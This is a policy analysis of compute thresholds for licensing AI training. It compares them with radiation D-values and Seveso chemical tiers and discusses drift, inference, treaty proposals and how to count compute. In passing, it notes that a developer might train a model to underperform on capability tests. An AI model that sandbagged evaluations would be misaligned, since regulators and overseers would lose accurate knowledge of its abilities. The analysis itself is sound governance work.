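The argument that compute tracks harm relies on three correlations: more training compute goes with lower loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token), lower loss with more capability, and more capability with more risk. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, say that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

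The evidence is strongest for the first link. Erben and colleagues reproduce the research group Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which loss clearly tends to fall as runs get larger. These regularities, known as scaling laws, also let developers forecast a model's loss before paying for the run.

The link between loss and capability is weaker. Compute predicts a model's average score over many tasks reasonably well but is unreliable for any single task. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these the trend reversed at still larger sizes. This is a problem for a licensing authority, which is likely to be more concerned with one particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, than with average performance.

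The last link depends on the model, but also on how many people want to do harm with it, whether defenders gain more from it than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Risk at a given level of compute could therefore fall over time, for example if software companies used AI to fix their vulnerabilities before attackers exploited them.

Each imperfect link also weakens the relationship between compute and risk. As a made-up example, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody seems to have measured the last link, and there is no equivalent of the rule that converts kilograms of explosive into a safe distance.

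Compute thresholds suit specialised models even less well. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools built for particular biological tasks generally take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and that their abilities depend much more on data quality. A threshold high enough to spare most general-purpose developers would miss nearly all of these tools, and lowering it to include them would bring in a great many laboratories.

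According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but treats it as the most appropriate measure for now.

### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws mostly describe pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in a second phase, post-training. This phase increasingly includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

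In August 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because post-training usually took about 1% as much, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The Chinese company DeepSeek then spent roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters. They admit that they probably wouldn't have foreseen the growth in post-training a year earlier. Hardly any other leading developer publishes how it splits compute between the two phases, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the split has changed since.

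Adding reinforcement learning makes the compute total complete, but the total still doesn't track capability as it once did, because an operation used in post-training can improve a model far more than one used in pre-training. In one experiment, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. On those figures, an improved model trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26.

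They answer that developers improve the large models too, so the ranking stays mostly the same. That is a fair reply if the threshold is meant to find the most capable models of the day, but a weaker one if it is meant to find every model above a fixed level of danger.

Erben and colleagues write that a compute threshold would fail completely if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving the same ones with little extra compute. Capabilities would rise while the FLOP count stayed the same, and lowering the threshold to compensate would cover many harmless models. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, because training compute was still growing fast.

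### Compute spent when the model runs

Running a finished model, known as inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated a million tokens of reasoning about one hard problem, it would use about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. That is roughly a fifty-millionth of its training compute, too little to exceed any sensible threshold on a single use. But total inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed about 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could process that many in 11 days at the same utilisation.

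Developers can to some extent trade training compute for inference compute by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini is an example. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that this would make laws tied to the scale of pre-training less effective, and that many more companies might reach the frontier by different routes. Part of the argument relied on press reports, disputed at the time, that pre-training was running out of good data, but the point about reasoning doesn't depend on those reports.

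*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) concluded in September that existing regimes attach no obligation to inference. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

The finding rests on a comparison of only three regimes: the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order and a non-statutory British code of practice. Only the AI Act is binding law today, and the comparison omits the American state laws. Biden's order also had the separate reporting duty for large clusters, which applied to hardware that could run models as well as train them. Still, the gap looks real for thresholds based on training compute, since Erben and colleagues deliberately leave inference by later users out of their total.

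The gap matters more for models below the threshold than for those above it. The developer of a model above the threshold may have to test it, and the testers can run it for as long as they like on each task. The serious problem is a model that stays below the threshold and becomes dangerous when someone spends heavily on running it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. Erben and colleagues rely on this power in their reply to Hooker, a researcher who argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were a poor guide to risk because smaller models often outperform larger ones.

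A licence for clusters, measured in FLOP/s, would cover inference directly, but also a lot of ordinary cloud computing. Another option is to put duties on the companies that run models for customers. Ansari rated 20 technical tools for monitoring or controlling inference and found that commercial technology already existed for 15, but that none was adequate against a state that ran the models itself.

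### Whether a filter is enough for a licence

Heim and Koessler accept most of the criticisms but reply that compute only has to work as a first filter, after which evaluations of the selected models should determine which safeguards are necessary. They compare this with ecological risk assessment in the United States, where officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and with the EU's rules for online platforms, which require a platform to assess its risks once it reaches 45 million monthly users. In both cases, crossing the threshold leads to an assessment but doesn't require anyone to stop and wait for permission.

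FLOP is clearly the best measure for filtering training runs before they start. Capability tests are closer to what people worry about, but they need a model to test, and a developer might train it to underperform. Another measure, "effective compute", adjusts the FLOP count for improvements in algorithms. Calculating it would require people to agree on a measure of performance and then test the finished model against it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet.

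But they also propose that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duty attached to it should be. This is a problem for a licence. Notifying the authority takes little effort, but waiting for permission that might never come is a heavy burden, and a refusal is about as final as a regulatory decision can be. They do allow stricter duties when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. They also allow precautions such as good security when the developer can drop them later if the model proves harmless.

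A compute licence could fit within those exceptions if the FLOP count determined only who had to apply and the authority refused applications only for other reasons, such as poor security. A large developer with a harmless model would then spend some time and money applying, which is tolerable when there are few applicants.

The errors below the threshold are harder to accept. Someone who keeps slightly less gunpowder than the threshold can cause a slightly smaller explosion, but a model well below a compute threshold could be more dangerous than one above it, and its developer would need no permission. A power of designation like the Commission's would help, but officials would normally have to see what a model could do before designating it, and by then it would already have been trained. The power could therefore support a licence for release, but not one for training. A legislature worried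 mostly about dangerous models from small runs would get little from a training licence based on FLOP, however carefully it defined the unit.

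## Setting the thresholds and tiers

Once a legislature has chosen a unit, it has to set a threshold. For radioactive material, scientists start with an injury and calculate how much of each isotope could cause it. Nobody can do the same for training compute yet, and lawmakers have mostly picked round numbers close to the compute used to train the largest models of the day.

### From an injury to a number

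An isotope's D-value is the amount of radioactivity that could kill someone, or leave them with a permanent injury that lowers their quality of life, if nobody controlled the source. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives D-values for more than 400 isotopes in *Dangerous Quantities of Radioactive Material (D-Values)* (2006).

The calculation covers accidents in which an intact source loses its shielding and someone carries it in a pocket for ten hours or spends days in the same room. It also covers fires and explosions that scatter the material, so that people breathe it in or swallow it. For each accident, the scientist divides the dose that would cause severe injury by the dose that one becquerel would deliver. This gives an activity in becquerels, and the lowest activity across all the accidents becomes the D-value. Someone still has to judge which accidents to include, and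 the IAEA asks only for a "reasonable scenario".

Ionactive's *Sealed source category and the 'D' value*, a training page from a radiation safety consultancy, gives D-values of 100 GBq for caesium-137, 60 GBq for polonium-210 and 60,000 GBq for nickel-63. (A gigabecquerel, or GBq, is a billion decays per second.) Nickel-63's radiation is too weak to get through skin, so it takes 600 times as much activity as caesium-137 to be dangerous. Polonium-210's radiation can't get through skin either, but its D-value is low because D-values also account for accidents that scatter the material, and a tiny amount of polonium-210 inside the body can kill.

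The IAEA then sorts sources into five categories by dividing their activity by the D-value. Category 3 starts at the D-value itself, Category 2 at ten times that and Category 1 at a thousand times. Weaker sources go into Categories 4 and 5. In terabecquerels (TBq), which are thousands of GBq, the thresholds for four common isotopes are:

| Isotope | Category 3 | Category 2 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
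| Cobalt-60 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Caesium-137 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Americium-241 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Californium-252 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 20 |

Less than a milligram of cobalt-60 is enough to reach Category 3. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Categories of radiation sources*, handling an unshielded Category 1 source for more than a few minutes would probably cause permanent injury, and being close to it for a few minutes to an hour would probably be fatal.

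The 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives a rough check on the scale. Scrap collectors took apart an abandoned radiotherapy source containing about 51 TBq of caesium-137, and four people died. The source's activity was about 510 times the D-value, in the upper part of Category 2.

The D-value is calculated, but the multiples of 10 and 1,000 are round numbers people chose, and legislatures use them differently. The table of US thresholds on FindLaw covers only Categories 1 and 2, where American rules add security duties such as background checks. The Euratom directive, in the text on EU Monitor, uses the D-value itself to define a "high-activity" sealed source, so a 0.1 TBq americium source counts as high-activity in Europe but is below the American security threshold. Both legislatures used the same estimate of harm and differed only in how cautious they were. A legislature setting a compute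 threshold also has to decide how cautious to be, but it has no such estimate to start from.

### Two tiers for chemical sites

The EU's Seveso III Directive sets two quantity thresholds for most dangerous substances. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine enters the lower tier, where the operator must notify the authority and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it enters the upper tier, where the operator must also write a detailed safety report and an emergency plan, and give local authorities the information they need to plan for emergencies outside the site. Inspectors normally visit lower-tier sites at least every three years and upper-tier sites every year.

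A site enters the lower tier if it holds 50 tonnes of ammonia and the upper tier if it holds 200 tonnes. A site with 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, goes straight into the upper tier.

The directive's upper-tier rules are close to a licensing requirement, though the directive does not itself require a licence. Before a new upper-tier site starts operating, the authority must examine its safety report, and it must prohibit operation if the precautions are seriously deficient.

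The directive gives no formula for its thresholds, which seem to come from a mix of toxicology, expert judgement, negotiation and past accidents. In 2001, a few hundred tonnes of off-specification ammonium nitrate exploded at a plant in Toulouse and killed 31 people. Two years later the EU added an entry for such material, with thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes. So an established hazard regime can work without thresholds derived as systematically as D-values, although its regulators have had many accidents to learn from.

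Seveso also sets default thresholds for each class of hazard, with separate entries for substances that need different ones. Chlorine's class would give it thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, but its own entry lowers them to 10 and 25. A compute law could similarly combine a general threshold with lower ones for especially worrying kinds of model.

The chlorine tiers are only a factor of 2.5 apart, which would be too narrow for compute. If the compute used in a developer's largest runs grew four- to five-fold a year, as it did for notable models up to 2024, the developer would cross a tier that wide in about seven months. The two accepted ways of counting a run's compute can also give results that differ by a factor of two. Tiers for compute probably need to be at least a factor of ten wide.

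### The numbers already in law

None of the existing compute thresholds triggers a licence for training, but they are the obvious starting point for anyone drafting one.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Where the number came from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, report incidents and secure the model | Roughly the scale of GPT-4 | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
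| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publication and incident reporting, with more duties for large developers | Same figure as the US order | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety plans and incident reporting | Same figure as the US order | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, alongside other criteria | Risk assessment and management | Same figure as the US order | In force since January 2026 |
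| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting to the government | Above any model known in October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |

Neither the EU nor the White House seems to have published a calculation linking its threshold to a particular harm. In December 2023 the European Commission explained that 10^25 FLOP covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of the time. That fits the wording of the AI Act, which, as Erben and colleagues explain, concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, so President Biden's threshold was about five times that and would have applied first to the next generation of models.

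The tenfold difference between the European and American figures equals only about a year and a half of frontier progress at the growth rate just mentioned.

Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, much as Seveso does for chlorine. It was a thousandth of the general threshold, which makes sense because such models need so little compute. A note by the law firm Fenwick, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that the order's hardware threshold applied to single data centres with fast internal networks, and that developers were getting better at training across slower connections.

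In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. A licensing law could allow the same thing, but the developer would need an answer before training, when there is no finished model to use as evidence. It would have to argue from the design, for example that the model would only forecast the weather.

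It is hard to say exactly how many models now exceed these thresholds, because most leading developers don't publish their training compute. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. If the number grows at a steady rate between those two points, it should be between 50 and 80 today. For 10^26, the paper forecasts 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Perhaps three models had passed that mark by mid-2025, and the same method gives 10 to 16 today. These are very rough estimates, and the second depends heavily on whether the starting figure of three is right.

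An authority could probably examine 10 to 16 models properly, especially since some of them belong to the same few companies. It might manage 50 to 80, but Kumar and Manning expect the number of models added each year to keep rising. A licence threshold of 10^25 that is workable at first could therefore become unworkable within a few years.

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a poll of 166 experts in the autumn of 2024, found them divided over what role compute thresholds should play and how to set them. LawAI, a legal research institute, sensibly points out that most things governments regulate vary continuously, with no sudden change at any particular number, and that governments set thresholds anyway. That justifies a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 10^25 and 10^26.

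### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Some proposals for international agreements would ban the largest training runs altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that four specify thresholds.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest thresholds. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) propose the highest thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes thresholds in between.

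| Proposal | Lesser duties from | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (reporting) | 10^27 FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as a ban for Al Ramiah and colleagues, who mention it more loosely, as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. Koopmanschap and Barten also class Aguirre's 10^25 as a licensing threshold, but in Aguirre's essay crossing it triggers reports to a regulator. The essay's licences are separate and have tiers that depend on capability.

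The middle band in Scher and colleagues' agreement, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, is in effect a licensing regime because it includes powers to refuse and suspend training runs, although they call its lower edge the "Monitored Threshold". A run in this band can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, and the international authority can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities.

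All these proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, yet the highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, progress in algorithms would take more than six years to reduce the compute needed by a factor of a thousand.

Much of the gap comes from what else each proposal includes. Aguirre's cap backs up other rules. Developers of the most dangerous systems would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, and their executives could face personal criminal liability in some cases. Aguirre accepts that a compute cap would have to be quite low to stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and relies on liability and licensing to govern those systems. Scher and colleagues propose no such liability or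 licensing, and rely on the cap, chip tracking and a ban on some AI research.

The proposals also differ in whether their limits fall above or below existing models. Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it was above any system trained by early 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the frontier, at 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent for limits below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

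In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. MIRI also expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve as much as a run three to nine times larger does now. Even so, MIRI describes its threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence.

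MIRI gave less weight to enforcement, though it acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, which favours a higher threshold.

MIRI's argument is strong if a superintelligence would be catastrophic and the danger point could be close. But uncertainty about where that point lies doesn't lead to any particular threshold, because the same reasoning would support 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP. MIRI doesn't go lower because that would mean giving up useful AI, and people who think catastrophe is less likely will give more weight to that loss. They can also point out that models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP have not caused a catastrophe so far.

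For a national licence, MIRI's lower threshold looks impractical. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $7,000 to $14,000, which many university groups could afford. An authority would have to approve many small projects, most of them harmless. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, on the other hand, could ban runs that are already happening. The largest runs of early 2025 probably used a few times 10^26 FLOP, and developers may well have passed 10^27 since then.

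### Drift

A compute threshold needs regular correction because algorithms keep improving, whereas a lethal dose of radiation stays the same from year to year. Padilla, Olivas and colleagues (2022) recalculated some D-values in *Calculation of Dangerous Values for Radionuclides Considered by the IAEA Code*, but such revisions reflect better models of exposure rather than changes in how dangerous the material is.

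MIRI takes its three-fold annual fall from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. The nine-month doubling time given earlier equals about 2.5-fold a year. MIRI adds that more recent data, unpublished when it wrote, suggest a much faster fall.

To keep a threshold at the same level of capability, an official would divide it by the annual rate once for each year that passes:

new threshold = old threshold ÷ (annual rate)^years

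A threshold of 10^26 FLOP set today would therefore need to be 10^26 ÷ 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in December 2028. At the 2.5-fold rate, it would need to be 1.6 × 10^25. If the rate were ten-fold, an assumption chosen to illustrate MIRI's remark, it would need to be 10^24. Within two years, the threshold could thus need to fall from the American figure almost to the European one, or to the level of MIRI's proposed ban.

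The average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Even if an official lowered the threshold by a third every few months, it would still be too high after an invention like that.

All of this assumes the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day, the threshold has to rise. If training compute kept growing four- to five-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would need to rise to between 1.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 after two years to keep the same position relative to the frontier. The right threshold for December 2028 could therefore be about 10^25 for the first purpose or about 2 × 10^27 for the second.

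Erben and colleagues recommend targeting the frontier, and suggest a compute threshold that captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This keeps the authority's workload manageable and suits a law concerned with unfamiliar risks, which tend to appear first in the most advanced models. It works less well for known dangers, such as help with making a pathogen. The threshold would rise as the frontier advanced, so in 2028 a developer could train, without permission, a model as capable as one that needed a licence in 2026. That is a problem unless society has learned to handle the danger in the meantime.

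A falling threshold creates another problem because it reaches more and more people. The hardware needed to reach it gets smaller as well as cheaper to use. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With a three-fold improvement each year, in about two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 do now. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that authorities would find hidden facilities increasingly hard to detect as the relevant size shrinks.

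For this reason, Scher and colleagues would try to stop the drift by restricting research into better training methods. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. They describe such restrictions as normally a bad idea but consider them necessary here, because otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Their position is consistent, but a country that only wanted to license large training runs would be adopting a far more intrusive policy to keep one threshold stable. The restrictions also wouldn't work for one country alone, since researchers elsewhere would keep publishing.

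### Ways to move the threshold

The simplest way to change a threshold is for the legislature to vote on it. A vote gives the change the most democratic authority and suits hazards that stay the same. The Commission can update several of Seveso's technical annexes by itself, but changing the quantities of chlorine or ammonia takes new legislation. For AI, a vote may be too slow. Aguirre notes that the AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect, and if the compute needed for a given capability fell three-fold each year, it would fall by a factor of 47 in that time. To speed up changes, California's law has a state department recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature still has to adopt them.

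A regulator can change a threshold faster than a legislature can. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. South Korea's law leaves the number to a presidential decree. But officials may not use this power, or may use it under pressure from the companies they regulate. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring a published review every six or twelve months that gives reasons for keeping or changing the number.

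Scher and colleagues would also let the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it. Ordinary drift over 30 days is only about 9%, so this emergency power is mainly useful for sudden discoveries like the transformer. A national licensing authority could have a similar power, with approval by a minister or a court.

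A third option is to write a formula into the law, for instance that the threshold falls to a third of its value each year. Developers could then plan years ahead, and the legislature wouldn't have to vote on each change. But the formula's rate could be wrong. If the threshold should have fallen to a tenth of its value each year, it would be about 11 times too high after two years. If it should have fallen only by half each year, it would be less than half of what it should be after two years, and the authority would be licensing weaker models than the legislature intended.

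A formula can also tie the threshold to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run, and forecast that it would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. This would suit Erben and colleagues' aim well. It would be awkward for a licence, though, because one company's record-breaking run could suddenly release all its smaller rivals from the requirement. Someone would also have to know the size of the largest run, which a developer might keep secret. In January 2025 the United States issued a somewhat similar rule, which required export licences for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, so its scope would have shrunk as open models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that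 it would drop the rule.

The authority can use capability tests to measure the drift instead of assuming it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of tests and adjusting the threshold when one reaches a given score with less compute than before. If the least compute used to reach a certain score fell from 10^26 FLOP one year to 2 × 10^25 the next, the authority would divide the threshold by five. They don't trust tests to detect every danger, but this method needs only a reasonable measure of general ability. They still want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The results also always come a little late, since someone has to train the more efficient model before anyone can test it.

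Tests can also be used alongside the threshold. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes licensing developers based on their models' compute and general intelligence scores, and exceeding the limit on either may be enough to require a licence. Like the Commission's power to designate smaller models, a test score comes too late to stop the training.

The most practical way to set the threshold for a training licence is probably a default formula that the regulator can override. The threshold would fall each year at a rate estimated from tests, so the law would roughly keep up with the technology even if officials did nothing. The regulator could speed up or halt the decline if it published its reasons, and the legislature would limit how far the threshold could move. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* would similarly let an agency lower the cap as algorithms improve or raise it if that proves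 safe.

If the threshold can be lowered, the law needs a rule for developers who are newly above it. Seveso gives a site that becomes upper-tier up to two years to submit its safety report. That would be too long for AI, because a frontier run lasts only months. A licensing authority could instead announce perhaps 90 days ahead the date when each reduction takes effect, and apply it only to runs that start after that date. A developer could rush to start a run before then, so the law might also require a licence for any older run still going six months after that date.

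## Adding up separate amounts

A threshold of 10 tonnes or 10^26 FLOP means little unless the law defines which amounts count towards it. A factory may keep several chemicals, each below its own threshold, and a developer may train one model in many separate jobs. Hazardous-materials law has a standard method for adding up the factory's chemicals. Adding up the developer's computation is harder because people disagree about which operations to count towards a model.

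### The sum of fractions

Some isotopes are more harmful per becquerel than others, so regulators divide the amount of each isotope by that isotope's threshold, then add the results. If the sum is 1 or more, the duty applies.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix A to Part 37* puts the American Category 2 threshold at 1 TBq for caesium-137 and 0.3 TBq for cobalt-60. Suppose a hospital has 0.6 TBq of caesium-137 in one device and 0.15 TBq of cobalt-60 in another:

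0.6 ÷ 1 + 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

Neither source reaches Category 2 alone, but together they do. The same sum with the Category 1 thresholds of 100 and 30 TBq comes to 0.011, so the hospital is far below Category 1. A holder with several sources of the same isotope first adds up their activity, including that of any loose material.

The method suits the American rules because they are meant to stop people stealing radioactive material, and a thief who got into the hospital could take both devices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013) traces the rules to the attacks of September 2001.

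Seveso uses the same arithmetic for chemicals. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both lower-tier thresholds (10 and 50 tonnes), but the fractions again add up to 1.1, so it enters the lower tier. The operator does separate sums for health hazards, fire and explosion hazards, and environmental hazards. It can leave out a substance if the site has no more than 2% of the threshold quantity and stores it where it couldn't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

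### Same place, same owner, same time

The hospital's total also depends on how it stores the devices. North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) adds sources together if breaking through one barrier, such as a locked storeroom door, would give access to them all. If the hospital kept the devices in two separately locked rooms, it would not have to add them. For imports and exports, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the sum to each shipment, so the same two devices would be below the threshold if they were shipped separately.

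Under Seveso, an operator adds up all the hazardous substances it controls on a site. Two companies on neighbouring plots with 6 tonnes of chlorine each would both fall below the lower tier, although a fire could release all 12 tonnes. Rules that apply to each purchase separately have a similar weakness, as undercover US investigators showed by arranging to buy small radioactive sources that together reached a higher category.

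Thresholds also differ in the period they cover. Seveso counts the most a site has, or is likely to have, at any one time, which is the better measure for explosions. The US Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution, instead covers many factories that use more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of a listed chemical in a calendar year. Annual use is the better measure for slow pollution, and it includes factories that may never have much on site, like the workshop that ships its gunpowder every evening.

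In each case, which amounts should be added together depends on how the harm combines. Two piles of gunpowder in one shed explode together, but two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each are not equivalent to one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. Adding up all of a company's models would measure the size of the company, which a spending trigger does more simply. Operations combine when they train the same weights, so a training licence should add them up by model, regardless of which data centre ran them, which subsidiary paid for them or what year they were run.

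The sum of fractions might still be useful for models trained on a mix of data. President Biden's order applied its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, which left it unclear how to treat mixed training. A law could divide the biological training compute by 10^23 and the rest by 10^26, then add the results. A model with 7 × 10^22 FLOP of biological training and 4 × 10^25 FLOP of other training would score 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 and need a licence. The two parts may not add up as neatly as radiation doses do, but the formula would avoid arguments over what "primarily" means.

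### Bunching below the threshold

Any threshold gives people a reason to stop just short of it. Economists call the resulting cluster "bunching". To measure it, they estimate how many firms there would be at each size without the threshold, usually from the distribution of firm sizes further from the threshold, and compare that estimate with the actual number.

The best-known example is French labour law, where many duties begin at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the population of French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but they found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total cost to France at 3.4% of GDP, or 0.9% if wages could fall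 freely, so the figure depends heavily on their model's assumptions.

Some of this bunching is probably misreporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues reported in 2022 that the cluster at 49 employees was much weaker in payroll records than in the headcounts firms declared. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms with more than €6 million in revenue, and *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found firms bunching just below that amount too. A cluster below a threshold can therefore mean that firms are staying small, misreporting their size, or both.

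There is no obvious reason why the owner of a chemical store would behave differently, even though staff and revenue aren't hazards. Nobody seems to have measured bunching in compute, and doing so would be difficult. If only 10 to 16 models exceed 10^26 FLOP, there are too few to show what the distribution would look like without a threshold, and most outside estimates have errors large enough to hide a cluster.

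A developer that stops just below a compute threshold has a reason to get more capability out of each operation. Erben and colleagues call this selective pressure and warn that it could also steer researchers away from promising techniques that need a lot of compute.

### What belongs in a model's total

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. According to the Act's preamble, this includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) and generating synthetic data (training material that a model has produced).

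The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make this a general rule by counting all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the same developer does to it later, even after release, belongs to the same model. A developer whose model starts below the threshold therefore has to keep counting.

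Erben and colleagues use a narrower rule. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Failed or exploratory runs | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Doesn't count if others could reuse the data |
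| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if others could reuse the data |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training behind another model's weights, when the new model incorporates them | Counts | Depends on how the developer combines them |

The two sets of rules give the same result for reinforcement learning. A model's attempts at a problem are useful for training mainly because they show what that model currently gets right and wrong, so the compute used to produce them passes the second test. For AlphaGo Zero, the counted compute therefore includes the search behind each move, which used nearly all of the compute.

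They also agree that failed runs don't count, though a developer learns from them. The European Commission leaves out compute that helps only through lessons learned by people. Counting that compute fairly would be hard, because the lessons benefit every later model and some of them come from other companies' published work.

The main disagreement is over synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed the other 90 to find the best. Erben and colleagues compare reusable synthetic data to text written by people, which nobody counts the effort of producing, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble supports counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. They also want to avoid treating a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. Some companies have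 objected that only part of a synthetic dataset usually ends up in training, and that they can't isolate the compute used to generate that part.

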